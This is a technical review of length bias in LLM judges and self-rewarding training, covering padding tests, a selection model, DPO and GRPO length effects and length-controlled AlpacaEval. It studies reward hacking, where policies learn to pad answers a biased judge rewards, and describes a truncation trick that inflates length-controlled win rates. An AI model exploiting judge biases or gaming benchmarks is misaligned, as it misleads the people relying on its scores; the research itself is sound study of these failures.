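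Much of the gain from reasoning may come from better judgment in general rather than from exposing repetition, since reasoning also raised the same model's accuracy on ordinary pairs by 10.5 points. The wordier answers in this experiment were also worse to begin with, and reasoning could reveal their errors. In Soumik's padding test, both versions contain the same facts, so there is no error to find. A judge that reasons step by step may instead list the longer answer's details and give credit for each. This would explain why reasoning protected against padding in one study and increased the preference for it in the other, though neither study tested the explanation.

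The second situation is probably closer to a self-rewarding loop on everyday requests, where the same model writes all the answers and they often differ little in quality. *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that judge spoken answers, suggests that length matters most in such cases. Among pairs that people had rated as ties and whose transcripts differed by at least five tokens, every judge favored the longer answer. The preference hardly affected the overall ranking of the speech models, partly because ties made up only about a fifth of the data.

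### The audit that found almost no bias

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, reached a very different result. They tested 21 judges on 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench and defined verbosity bias as the correlation between two quantities, the difference in length between the answers and the judge's verdict. All 21 values were below 0.011. The audit included Soumik's five judges:

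| Judge | Padding score, plain prompt (Soumik) | Correlation of length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The two judges that did not favor padding have the highest correlations, although all five values are so small that their order means little.

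Both results can be correct because they come from different comparisons. Soumik compares two versions of one answer, so length is the main difference between them. Norman and colleagues compare answers that also differ in accuracy, relevance and style, and these differences decide most verdicts. A judge can therefore favor padding when answers are otherwise equal and still show almost no correlation with length across pairs that mostly differ in other ways too. The correlation also does not control for quality. If the longer answers in a test set are worse on average, an unbiased judge will produce a negative correlation, and one biased toward length could produce a correlation of zero.

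A reward model can penalize wordiness in a controlled comparison and still give higher rewards to longer answers across a collection of prompts. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models preferred correct answers to math problems over wrong ones. The correct answers were either normal length, averaging 171 words, or wordy, averaging 477. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer ones chose it less often, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for length bias. Yet one of these newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, gave higher rewards to longer answers on RewardBench 2, a mixed collection of prompts, with a correlation of 0.267 between length and reward.

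Dilution by other differences probably does not explain the whole gap between the two judge studies. In Soumik's MT-Bench sample, human raters called 24% of pairs ties. If a judge had a padding score of +0.40 on those pairs and length made no difference on the rest, the correlation would be roughly 0.24 × 0.40, or about 0.1, many times the values in the audit. Natural answers may differ less in length than the padded pairs did, which would lower the correlation. But with 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of 0.01 or 0.02 in either direction, so it is surprising that most of the 21 values are below 0.005.

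The way the audit combined verdicts might explain this. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, but their definition does not specify how they matched lengths to verdicts after a swap. If the length difference kept its original sign while the verdict changed position, a consistent preference for longer answers would count as positive in one order and negative in the other, and the two would cancel out. They plan to release the individual verdicts, which could show whether this happened. They also warn against concluding that verbosity bias is solved, because they used a single judge prompt and switched off or limited the reasoning of models that normally reason before answering.

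A third approach compares judges with people. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and found that 10 of 12 judges favored the longer answer more often than the annotators did. This comparison accounts for cases where the longer answer is better, as long as the annotators recognize them. The annotators checked facts where necessary and wrote a reason for each choice, which should have made them less likely to go by length. If they were still biased toward length, the comparison understates the judges' bias. Together with the padding test, this result makes it likely that many judges still favor length, though how much depends on the model and the prompt.

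### When the judge wrote the answers

A self-judge might be especially tolerant of padding in its own style. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured a related kind of leniency, which is how often a judge wrongly marked failed criteria as met. They divided each judge's rate for its own answers by its rate for answers from unrelated models. On programming problems, where running the code shows whether it works, eight of 12 judges were clearly more lenient toward their own answers. The ratio reached 20 for GPT-5, but GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts, so the ratio compares small error rates. On medical conversations, the ratios ranged from 0.71 to 1.54, so some judges were stricter with their own answers.

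General leniency of this kind would not by itself favor long answers in a self-rewarding loop, because all the candidates come from the same model and an equal bonus for each leaves their order unchanged. It would favor them if the judge were more lenient toward padded answers. One result suggests that this could happen. In the medical conversations, self-preference was stronger for criteria that penalize a fault than for criteria that reward a merit, and a rule against padding penalizes a fault.

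Soumik's experiment comes closest to directly testing whether a model is more lenient toward its own padding, because Gemini 2.5 Flash judged answers it had written in both short and long versions. Flash favored its longer versions by +0.24, so it did not reliably penalize its own padding. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama favored the same longer versions even more, so there is no sign that Flash was especially tolerant of its own text. A proper test would have each judge compare its own padding with equivalent padding by another model. None of these studies did that, so they leave open whether a self-judge is worse than an outside judge at penalizing padding.

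Soumik, Norman and colleagues, and Mikhailov and colleagues tested their judges on existing answers and did not train policies against them, so their results do not establish that a judge with low bias on a fixed test set would remain unbiased as a policy trains against it. Training changes the answers the judge has to score. If a judge gives no credit for plain repetition but does give credit for unnecessary examples, a test set with few answers of that kind will not reveal the bias, while a policy that happens to write such examples will earn more reward and learn to write more of them. In the WebGPT experiment, longer answers won only 55.7% of the original comparisons, but length accounted for almost all of the policy's gain in reward, which suggests that training can greatly magnify a weak preference for length. The experiment does not settle whether a judge with low bias would remain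 unbiased, because its reward model already had a strong length bias before the policy trained against it.

Fein and colleagues had reward models choose the best of 64 answers to the same prompt, without training a model on the choices. This is similar to how a self-rewarding loop picks the answer to train on. They compared two corrections for length bias. One estimates a single relationship between length and reward across all prompts, and the other removes a length-related signal inside the reward model. The second left less correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt. This suggests that a judge can look unbiased on average across a test set and still favor length in the comparisons that determine which answer a policy learns from.

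## How selection and optimization turn a small length bias into growth

A judge that weakly prefers longer answers can still produce training pairs in which the chosen answer is clearly longer. A self-rewarding loop trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and an answer with an unusually high score probably has more of everything the judge rewards, including length. A simple statistical model shows how large this effect can be.

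### The length gap between chosen and rejected answers

Suppose a judge gives each answer to a prompt the score

$$
S = q + b\,\ell + \varepsilon
$$

Here $q$ is the answer's quality and $\ell$ is its length, both in standard deviations from the average for that prompt. The number $b$ is the credit the judge gives for one extra standard deviation of length when quality is the same. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is random noise with variance $v$. If quality, length and noise are independent and normally distributed, the score has variance $1 + b^2 + v$, and its correlation with length is

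$$
\rho = \frac{b}{\sqrt{1+b^2+v}}
$$

An answer whose score is $z$ standard deviations above average then has an expected length $\rho z$ standard deviations above average. The expected length gap between the top and bottom answers is therefore $\rho$ times the expected gap between their standardized scores. For $N$ answers, that score gap is the expected range of $N$ draws from a normal distribution, $d_N$, which is 2.06 for four draws and 2.70 for seven. If the standard deviation of length is $s$ characters, then

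$$
\text{expected length gap} = \rho\, d_N\, s
$$

If $b = 0.3$, $v = 1$ and $s = 400$, the correlation between length and score is $0.3/\sqrt{2.09}$, or about 0.21, so length accounts for only 4% of the variation in scores. Yet the chosen answer is on average 171 characters longer than the rejected one when the policy writes four answers, and 224 characters longer when it writes seven. With four answers, the chosen one is longer in about 62% of pairs, close to the imbalance in the human and synthetic preference data described above.

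Averaging several judgments removes noise, because errors that vary from one attempt to the next cancel out. It does not remove the bias, which is the same in every attempt. With $m$ independent judgments, the noise variance falls from $v$ to $v/m$, and both gaps widen:

| Judgments per answer | Quality gap, 4 answers | Length gap, 4 answers | Quality gap, 7 answers | Length gap, 7 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
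| 1 | 1.42 SD | 171 characters | 1.87 SD | 224 characters |
| 3 | 1.73 SD | 207 characters | 2.27 SD | 272 characters |
| 11 | 1.89 SD | 227 characters | 2.49 SD | 299 characters |
| Unlimited | 1.97 SD | 237 characters | 2.59 SD | 311 characters |

Yuan and colleagues used four answers and three judgments. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which adds training for the judge, used seven answers and 11 judgments. With the same judge, the second setup would widen both the length gap and the quality gap by 44%, because in this model the length gap, in standard deviations, is always $b$ times the quality gap. More sampling and judging therefore speed up learning and length growth together, and only a less biased judge changes the proportion between them.

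*Meta-Rewarding* provides a rough check on the direction of the effect. It attributes a "length explosion" to pairing the top and bottom answers, and its main runs use a rule that favors shorter answers among those with similar scores. When the researchers switched the rule off for the fourth round of an ordinary self-rewarding loop, average length rose from 1,967 to 2,063 characters. The win rate rose by 1.5 points, while the length-controlled win rate fell by 0.2. The 5% increase in length is small, but it came from a single round, after three rounds that had held length down.

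### Where the model is too simple

The least realistic assumption is that quality and length are independent. Suppose instead that the judge has no length bias ($b = 0$), but longer answers tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.3 between length and quality. With four answers and one judgment each, the expected length gap is 175 characters, almost the same as the 171 produced by bias alone. A length gap in the training pairs therefore does not prove that the judge is biased. If both effects are present, the gap is 328 characters, and how much of it comes from each cannot be determined from the pairs alone.

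The model also assumes that the spread in answer quality stays constant. In the Llama 3.1 8B experiment described earlier, the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its original size over four rounds. If the spread in quality halves in the worked example and nothing else changes, the quality gap falls from 1.42 to 0.44 times the original standard deviation, but the length gap grows from 171 to 213 characters. Later rounds could therefore train the policy less on quality and more on length, even with the same judge.

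Real judges probably do not give the same credit for every extra paragraph either. A judge that rewards the second paragraph may ignore or penalize the sixth, in which case $b$ shrinks as answers grow. Some of a judge's errors about content will also recur in every attempt, so averaging removes less noise than the table implies. Real scores are whole numbers with a maximum of 5, which creates ties that do not occur in the model.

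### How the DPO loss depends on length

The length gap describes the training pairs, but how far the policy moves also depends on the loss. In DPO, the quantity $s(y)$, which measures how much more likely training has made an answer, is a sum over tokens. If $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average changes in log-probability per token for the chosen and rejected answers, and $T_w$ and $T_l$ are their lengths in tokens, the number inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss is

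$$
\text{margin} = \beta\,(T_w a_w - T_l a_l)
$$

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li et al., 2024) argues that this sum makes DPO overestimate the margin when the chosen answer is longer and underestimate it when it is shorter. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 0.03 per token and that of the rejected answer by 0.01. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin between a chosen answer of 400 tokens and a rejected one of 200 is 0.1 × (12 − 2) = 1. If the lengths are swapped, the margin is 0.1 × (6 − 4) = 0.2, although the changes per token are the same.

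The direction of this effect depends on whether the answers have become more or less likely. As noted earlier, DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answer. If the changes are −0.01 per token for the chosen answer and −0.03 for the rejected one, the pair with the longer chosen answer has a margin of 0.2 and the other pair has a margin of 1. DPO gives more weight to pairs with smaller margins, so the pair with the longer chosen answer gets a weight of $0.45\beta$ and the other pair gets $0.27\beta$.

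This could explain why two papers disagree about margins. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) found that the DPO loss on 1,000 random pairs was higher when the chosen answer was longer, which means that those pairs had smaller margins. The paper concludes that DPO prioritizes these pairs and so encourages verbosity. Lu and colleagues reach the same conclusion by claiming that such pairs have larger margins. Their reasoning is weaker, because an overestimated margin reduces a pair's weight, although a longer answer does contribute more terms to the update.

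Their experiments are more convincing. They trained Tulu 2 13B, an open chat model, on two sets of 27,000 pairs from the same public dataset. In one set the chosen answer was always longer, and in the other it was always shorter. The average score on five benchmarks was 50.99% after training on the first set and 40.59% after the second. They then changed the loss to use equal numbers of randomly sampled tokens from the two answers. The average for the second set rose to 49.73%, so most of the damage came from the way DPO adds up tokens, not from the labels.

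Length-normalized DPO goes further and divides each answer's sum by its number of tokens, so that the margin depends on the average change per token. In Lu and colleagues' version, both averages are then multiplied by the mean length of the two answers to keep the margin at its usual scale. When they trained Tulu 2 on the full dataset, both corrections reduced length growth:

| Tulu 2 13B | Average answer length (tokens) | Length-controlled win rate |
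|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 262 | 9.99% |
| DPO | 372 | 15.02% |
| DPO with equal numbers of sampled tokens | 339 | 17.60% |
| Length-normalized DPO | 283 | 14.53% |

Length-normalized DPO kept about nine-tenths of the gain in length-controlled win rate with only a fifth of the length growth, so most of the extra length in this run was unnecessary for the improvement. Ordinary DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, but this does not always make answers longer. When the researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same data with ordinary DPO, its answers went from 421 tokens to 422. They attribute this to the extensive preference training the model had already received.

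Some versions of the loop also feed the sum back into the labels by scoring answers with $s(y)$ instead of a judge prompt. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) found that the chosen answers in such pairs were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. The policy's own answers can also become longer than the answers it trained on. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) links length exploitation in DPO to the policy moving beyond the range of its training data. Lu and colleagues cite this work for the finding that DPO-trained models tend to write answers almost twice as long as those they trained on.

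### How the GRPO loss depends on length

GRPO weights each answer by its advantage $A_i$, which is its score standardized within the group, instead of picking the top and bottom answers. In the statistical model above, the average product of advantage and standardized length is roughly $\rho$. A biased judge therefore still pulls the policy toward longer answers, but a larger group does not increase the pull.

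The original loss adds a length effect of its own, because it averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers. With $G$ answers in the group, every token in answer $i$ gets the weight

$$
\frac{A_i}{G\,T_i}
$$

If four answers score 3, 4, 4 and 5, the worst has an advantage of −1.4. Each of its tokens gets a weight of −0.0035 if the answer is 100 tokens long, but only about −0.0009 if it is 400 tokens long. A long bad answer therefore receives a weaker penalty per token than a short one. Among good answers, the effect favors short ones, because each of their tokens receives more reinforcement.

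Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this problem in reinforcement learning on math problems, where a program checks the final answer. Their fix, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and no longer divides the advantage by the standard deviation. When they trained Qwen2.5 1.5B with each method, answers grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, answers kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems, without reducing accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO makes two changes, the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from no longer dividing by length. They also found the same division in all five open-source implementations of PPO they examined, although PPO's formula does not include it.

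Later work has questioned how much this matters. Within each group, the positive and negative advantages add up to zero, so the push toward short good answers can offset the push toward long bad ones. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, therefore judge the net effect in GRPO to be small. They also compared GRPO with GSPO, a related method that also averages over the tokens of each answer but discards updates for whole answers at a time. With everything else the same, answers grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO. They attribute the shortening to GSPO discarding more updates from bad answers than from good ones, which leaves the push toward short good answers dominant. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports a consistent result for a simpler training method, in which training on both wrong and correct answers led to longer outputs than training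 on correct answers alone.

A common alternative averages over all tokens in the group at once, but *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this introduces another length effect. If good answers average 300 tokens and bad ones 200, the good answers get 1.5 times as much total weight. In three of the paper's four comparisons on math problems, averaging within each answer gave higher final accuracy than averaging over all tokens. *VL Norm* (2025) and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) add that removing the division by length makes updates noisier.

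Dr. GRPO's more important limitation in a self-rewarding loop is that it corrects the optimizer and not the reward. Its updates follow the reward more closely, so if the judge favors longer answers, the policy will still learn to write them. It could even learn this faster, because Dr. GRPO removes the division by length, which weakens the reinforcement of long, high-scoring answers. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends Dr. GRPO when length rises but accuracy does not. That advice is reasonable when a program checks the answers, but in a self-rewarding loop a biased judge can cause the same pattern, and changing the loss would not fix it.

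### What carries growth from one round to the next

One round of selection and training makes the policy's answers somewhat longer. The next round samples from this longer distribution, and if the judge still prefers the longer answers within each group, length increases again. How fast it increases depends partly on whether answers become more varied in length as they grow. Suppose the average starts at 2,000 characters and rises in each round by the full length gap, which is 171 characters in the first round. After three rounds, the average reaches 2,513 if the spread stays at 400 characters and 2,558 if the spread grows in proportion to the average, so three rounds are too few to tell these patterns apart.

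In Yuan and colleagues' run, length grew faster in the second round of DPO. A feedback effect could explain this, but so could the training data, since that round used 75% more pairs.

Starting each round from the previous model also matters. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a model a trait such as superstitious optimism, then ran repeated rounds of DPO with the latest model's answers as chosen and the original model's as rejected. When each round started from the previous model, the trait often grew stronger, in some runs to an extreme. When each round started from the original model, the trait grew only in a setup with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and it stopped growing after the second round. Yuan and colleagues' loop resembles the first condition because it also continues from the previous model. But Roe and colleagues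 did not study length, and no judge selected their pairs.

Whether growth continues also depends on how the judge changes during training. A frozen judge scores responses the same way throughout, so they can keep getting longer while it still rewards extra length at the lengths they have reached. The earlier run with Auto-J as a fixed judge suggests that this can happen.

In the original loop, training the policy to write differently also changes the weights it uses for judging, so the judge's length bias could grow, shrink or stay the same. *Meta-Rewarding* measured how often the judge in an ordinary self-rewarding loop agreed with GPT-4 on 170 fixed pairs. Agreement over four rounds was 56.5%, 52.7%, 55.7% and 53.0%, with no clear trend, but this does not measure length bias separately. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang, Tian and colleagues propose that a judge and a policy that change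 together often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. If padding is one of these blind spots, the changes in the judge will not correct it.

A third option is to train the judge directly, which can reduce $b$ if the training signal penalizes the judge for rewarding padding. But this can also create new problems. After two rounds of judge training in *Meta-Rewarding*, the average score for answers from the same starting model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7, which left less room to distinguish good answers from better ones.

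### What can stop the growth

A score ceiling removes the incentive to write more once short answers also receive full marks. If all the answers to a prompt score 5, they tie, and Yuan and colleagues' procedure discards the pair. But averaging makes exact ties rarer. With 11 judgments, a single 4 among the 5s lowers an answer's average to 4.91, which is enough to form a pair. Near the ceiling, the loop may therefore continue to train on pairs that differ mainly in noise and length. GRPO has a similar weakness because it magnifies small differences in score.

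A KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, limits growth more directly. Reinforcement learning with this penalty maximizes

$$
\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)
$$

where $r$ is the reward and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' answer distributions are apart. The best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If length is normally distributed under the reference model and the reward includes $b\,\ell$, this policy's answers are longer by $b/\beta$ standard deviations and no more. With $b = 0.3$, $\beta = 1$ and a spread of 400 characters, that is 120 characters.

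The limit holds only while the reference model stays the same. If each round uses the latest policy as its reference, the increase repeats and totals 480 characters after four rounds. Resetting the reference for $T$ rounds has the same effect as training once with a penalty $T$ times weaker, if the judge does not change and each round reaches its optimum. Roe and colleagues reset the reference in every round, which may help explain why their traits could keep growing despite the penalty built into DPO. Lu and colleagues got mixed results from updating the reference during DPO. Tulu 2's answers grew from 372 to 400 tokens, but Llama 3's shrank from 422 to 403.

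Liu, Chen and colleagues leave out the KL penalty, arguing that a program that checks answers stays accurate however much the policy changes. That argument does not apply to a judge model, which may be less reliable on answers unlike those it learned from.

A token cap is certain to stop growth, but only at the cap, which may be far above the most useful length. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on math problems with a cap of 16,000 tokens. Without a length penalty, the model's answers to the AIME 2024 competition problems averaged more than 12,000 tokens, and 19.5% were correct. In the best run with a penalty, answers averaged about 6,600 tokens, and 24.7% were correct.

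## Comparing answers at equal length

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the length-controlled win rate, which corrects AlpacaEval for differences in answer length. The original benchmark ignored length because human raters showed a similar preference for long answers, but once it had a public leaderboard, models could rank higher by writing longer answers. Papers such as *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, still use both the length-controlled win rate and the raw one.

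### The regression behind the length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression, which adds up several terms and passes the sum through the function $\sigma$ to get a probability. In this case, it is the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer to the baseline's:

$$
P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\mu}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta}{\text{sd}(\Delta)}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{\psi\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)
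$$

The model term $\mu$ measures how strong the model is compared with the baseline, apart from length. $\Delta$ is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, and $\text{sd}(\Delta)$ is its standard deviation across prompts. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly the verdicts depend on length. The tanh function is 0.76 at one standard deviation, 0.96 at two and never more than 1, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is how difficult instruction $x$ is for the baseline, and $\psi$ is how much that difficulty affects the model's chances.

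The researchers estimate the difficulties once, from a leaderboard of more than 120 models, and then fit the other parameters separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions.

This example omits the instruction term and uses a model term of −0.5 and a length coefficient of 0.8. For answers one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. Adding the model term gives 0.11, which corresponds to a raw win rate of 52.7%. With the length term set to zero, $\sigma(-0.5)$ gives a controlled win rate of 37.8%. According to the regression, the model's slight lead in the raw win rate comes from length.

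The length correction raises the score of a model that writes less than the baseline, whose answers average 2,049 characters. This explains why the length-controlled win rate in Zhou and colleagues' run with Mistral 7B Instruct started 7 points above the raw rate, when the model's answers were shorter than the baseline's, and ended 4 points below it, when they were longer.

### How well the correction works

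To test the measure, Dubois and colleagues asked the same models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for detail. Its length-controlled rate moved much less, from 41.9% to 51.6%. For Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, the length-controlled rate stayed between 23.0% and 23.7%, but for an older version of GPT-4 it ranged from 21.6% to 33.8%.

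Most of the change that remained after the length correction came from the concise answers. GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled win rate fell by 8.1 points when it wrote concisely and rose by 1.6 when it added detail. The correction may be too weak for short answers, or the concise answers may have been worse because they left things out. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, since the prompts changed content along with length.

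The researchers also compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with that of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking (since renamed) based on users' votes. Correcting for length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement could still be due to chance (p = 0.07), and Arena's voters may themselves prefer long answers. Ranking 38 different models is also easier than measuring progress between two training rounds of one model, where the true difference may be a point or two.

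### When extra length is part of the quality

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, a factor through which a model's other properties affect the judge's verdict. Training changes a model's answers in ways that make them longer, and the judge responds partly to the length. Setting the length term to zero removes the part of training's effect on the verdict that comes through length, whether the extra text was padding or something the reader needed.

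If a model learns to add useful details, such as the toxin warning in the rice example, its longer answers will win more often. Because the regression has no information about the content of the extra words, it estimates a larger $\phi$ and removes the credit for those details.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that longer answers win more often mainly because they contain more information. With GPT-4 as judge, answers made of three copies of a GPT-4 answer lost to the originals more often than they won, as did answers filled with broad, unrelated details. Answers written to cover all relevant aspects thoroughly did better than the originals. GPT-4 was therefore not simply rewarding length. However, these were crude forms of padding, and the subtler tests described earlier found a bias in several judges.

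Comparing answers at equal length also doesn't show whether that length suits the request. The controlled rate estimates how a model would do if it wrote as much as GPT-4 Turbo, or about 360 words per answer. By GPT-4's estimate in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, a paragraph or less was enough for 96% of the requests. The correction reduces the disadvantage for a model that learns to stop after one good paragraph, but it doesn't reward the model for writing answers of a more suitable length.

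### When a model never writes at the baseline's length

The regression can estimate the effect of length only if a model's answers are sometimes longer than the baseline's and sometimes about as long or shorter. If the answers were always at least two standard deviations longer, the tanh function would stay between 0.96 and 1, so with a length coefficient of 0.8 the length term would be close to 0.8 on every prompt. With a model term of −0.5, the sum would be about 0.3 and the raw win rate about 57%.

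A model term of 0.3 with a length coefficient of zero would predict nearly the same verdicts as a lower model term with a positive length coefficient, so the data give almost no basis for choosing between them. The controlled rate would be 57% in the first case and 38% in the second. The regression includes a small penalty on large length coefficients, which favors the higher figure. A model that is wordy on every prompt may therefore get almost no correction.

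D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, describe this as a failure of positivity, the requirement in causal inference that the data include both treated and untreated cases of each kind. They suspect it inflated one of their own results, a 7.0-point rise in the controlled rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct after it was trained to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The trained model wrote 1,883 characters more than before, and it gained only 2.45 points on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Their best model on that test gained 7.65 points, but its controlled rate rose by only 5.1.

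This is weak evidence of a failure. On a later version of MixEval-Hard with different questions, the two models' gains were much closer, at 5.05 and 5.95 points. A model that imitates GPT-4 Turbo could also write better everyday answers without having learned more facts, or it could score higher with a GPT-4 judge by sounding like GPT-4. Another of their runs is harder to explain, because its answers grew by 10,001 characters on average, yet its controlled rate rose by 1.9 points. Unless a few extremely long answers account for most of that growth, it is hard to believe the answers would have been better at the baseline's length.

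Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval prompts within five word ranges, which shows the correction at work over a wide span of lengths:

| Requested words | Average words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

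Between 146 and 708 words, the raw rate rose by 50 points and the controlled rate by 10. At 913 words, the raw rate fell by 4 points and the controlled rate by 18. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent, which would explain some of the decline. The rest may come from extrapolation, since at 913 words few answers can have been close to the baseline's length. If so, the estimate can be too low as well as too high.

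### How a model can game the correction

A developer could inflate a model's length-controlled win rate by cutting its weak answers to a few characters and leaving its best ones intact. The short answers lose, but the regression attributes those losses to length, so setting the length term to zero raises the model's win rate. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the controlled rate was 25.9%. Adding a penalty on the length coefficient, which is meant to prevent this, lowered the controlled rate to 12.2%.

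They also tried a simpler correction that averages the win rate on prompts where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and the win rate on prompts where it is shorter. The same trick raised that score by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression with its penalty. When they instead divided the win rate by a function of the average difference in length, the trick raised the score by only 3.6 points, but the score agreed slightly less well with Chatbot Arena.

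A self-rewarding loop is unlikely to learn the truncation trick, because it does not train on the controlled win rate. A more realistic problem is using that rate to choose among saved copies of a model. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from Meta and New York University, tested a version of Llama 3 8B trained to follow word limits and varied only the limit. The model's controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. Some of that range may reflect real differences in quality, because very tight limits remove content. But a gain of a few points between rounds could mean only that the model's answers have moved closer to the length that scores best on this measure.

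### Length-matched references

Hu and colleagues compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length, rather than correcting for length afterward. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, holds five GPT-4 Turbo answers to each prompt, one for each word range in the table above. It compares a 150-word answer with the reference from the 0–200 range, and a 500-word answer with the one from the 400–600 range. This isolates how well a model uses the length of its answer, without using a regression to estimate what a longer or shorter answer would have been like.

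The researchers also asked 25 people who work with language models to compare the answers. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo's answers won when it followed three different prompts:

| Prompt | Usual reference: people | Usual reference: judge | Length-controlled win rate | Matched reference: people | Matched reference: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
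| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the controlled win rate is unreliable because it differs so much from people's votes on the usual comparison. But those people were comparing answers of different lengths, and the controlled rate is supposed to remove the effect of length, so their votes on the matched comparison are a fairer standard. The controlled rate is within 2 points of those votes for the detailed answers, but 6 points too high for the concise ones and 9.5 too low for the answers in the last row. By this measure, the prompt in the last row did not improve GPT-4 Turbo's answers, yet people preferred those answers even at similar length.

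The two methods also define equal length differently. The regression estimates how the model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's, whereas AdapAlpaca uses reference answers about as long as the model's. The results can differ greatly when a model's relative strength depends on length. Llama 3 70B's concise answers had a length-controlled win rate of 25.7%, but people preferred them to a reference of matched length only 7.2% of the time.

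AdapAlpaca suggests that most of the gain from one kind of preference training is not just length. Hu and colleagues tested Tulu 2 models before and after DPO, which made their answers 39% to 45% longer:

| Tulu 2 | Gain from DPO, usual reference | Gain from DPO, matched reference | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.73 points | 3.20 points | 68% |
| 13B | 6.47 points | 5.10 points | 79% |
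| 70B | 8.33 points | 6.96 points | 84% |

These shares depend on the scale, because the models started with higher win rates against matched references, and a one-point gain is a smaller relative increase from 10% than from 4%. In log-odds, the scale used in logistic regression, the remaining shares are 53%, 56% and 67%. Matching by word range is also imprecise. A 190-word answer is compared with references that average 146 words, while a 210-word answer is compared with references that average 355. DPO moved the average answer length past the 200-word boundary at two of the three sizes, so the matched comparison may understate its benefit. GPT-4 also may not write equally well at every length, which would make some references easier to beat.

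### Length limits in the prompt

Many requests do not specify how much text the user wants. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* gives the example of asking for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which could call for a few sentences or several pages. The paper addresses this by adding a word limit to each prompt. An answer that exceeds the limit loses automatically, so a model cannot gain by writing more.

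The benchmark adds a length limit to each of 802 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large first answer each prompt without a limit. The shortest of the three answers becomes the baseline, and its length becomes the limit. If the tested model's answer stays within the limit, a judge that isn't given the limit compares it with the baseline.

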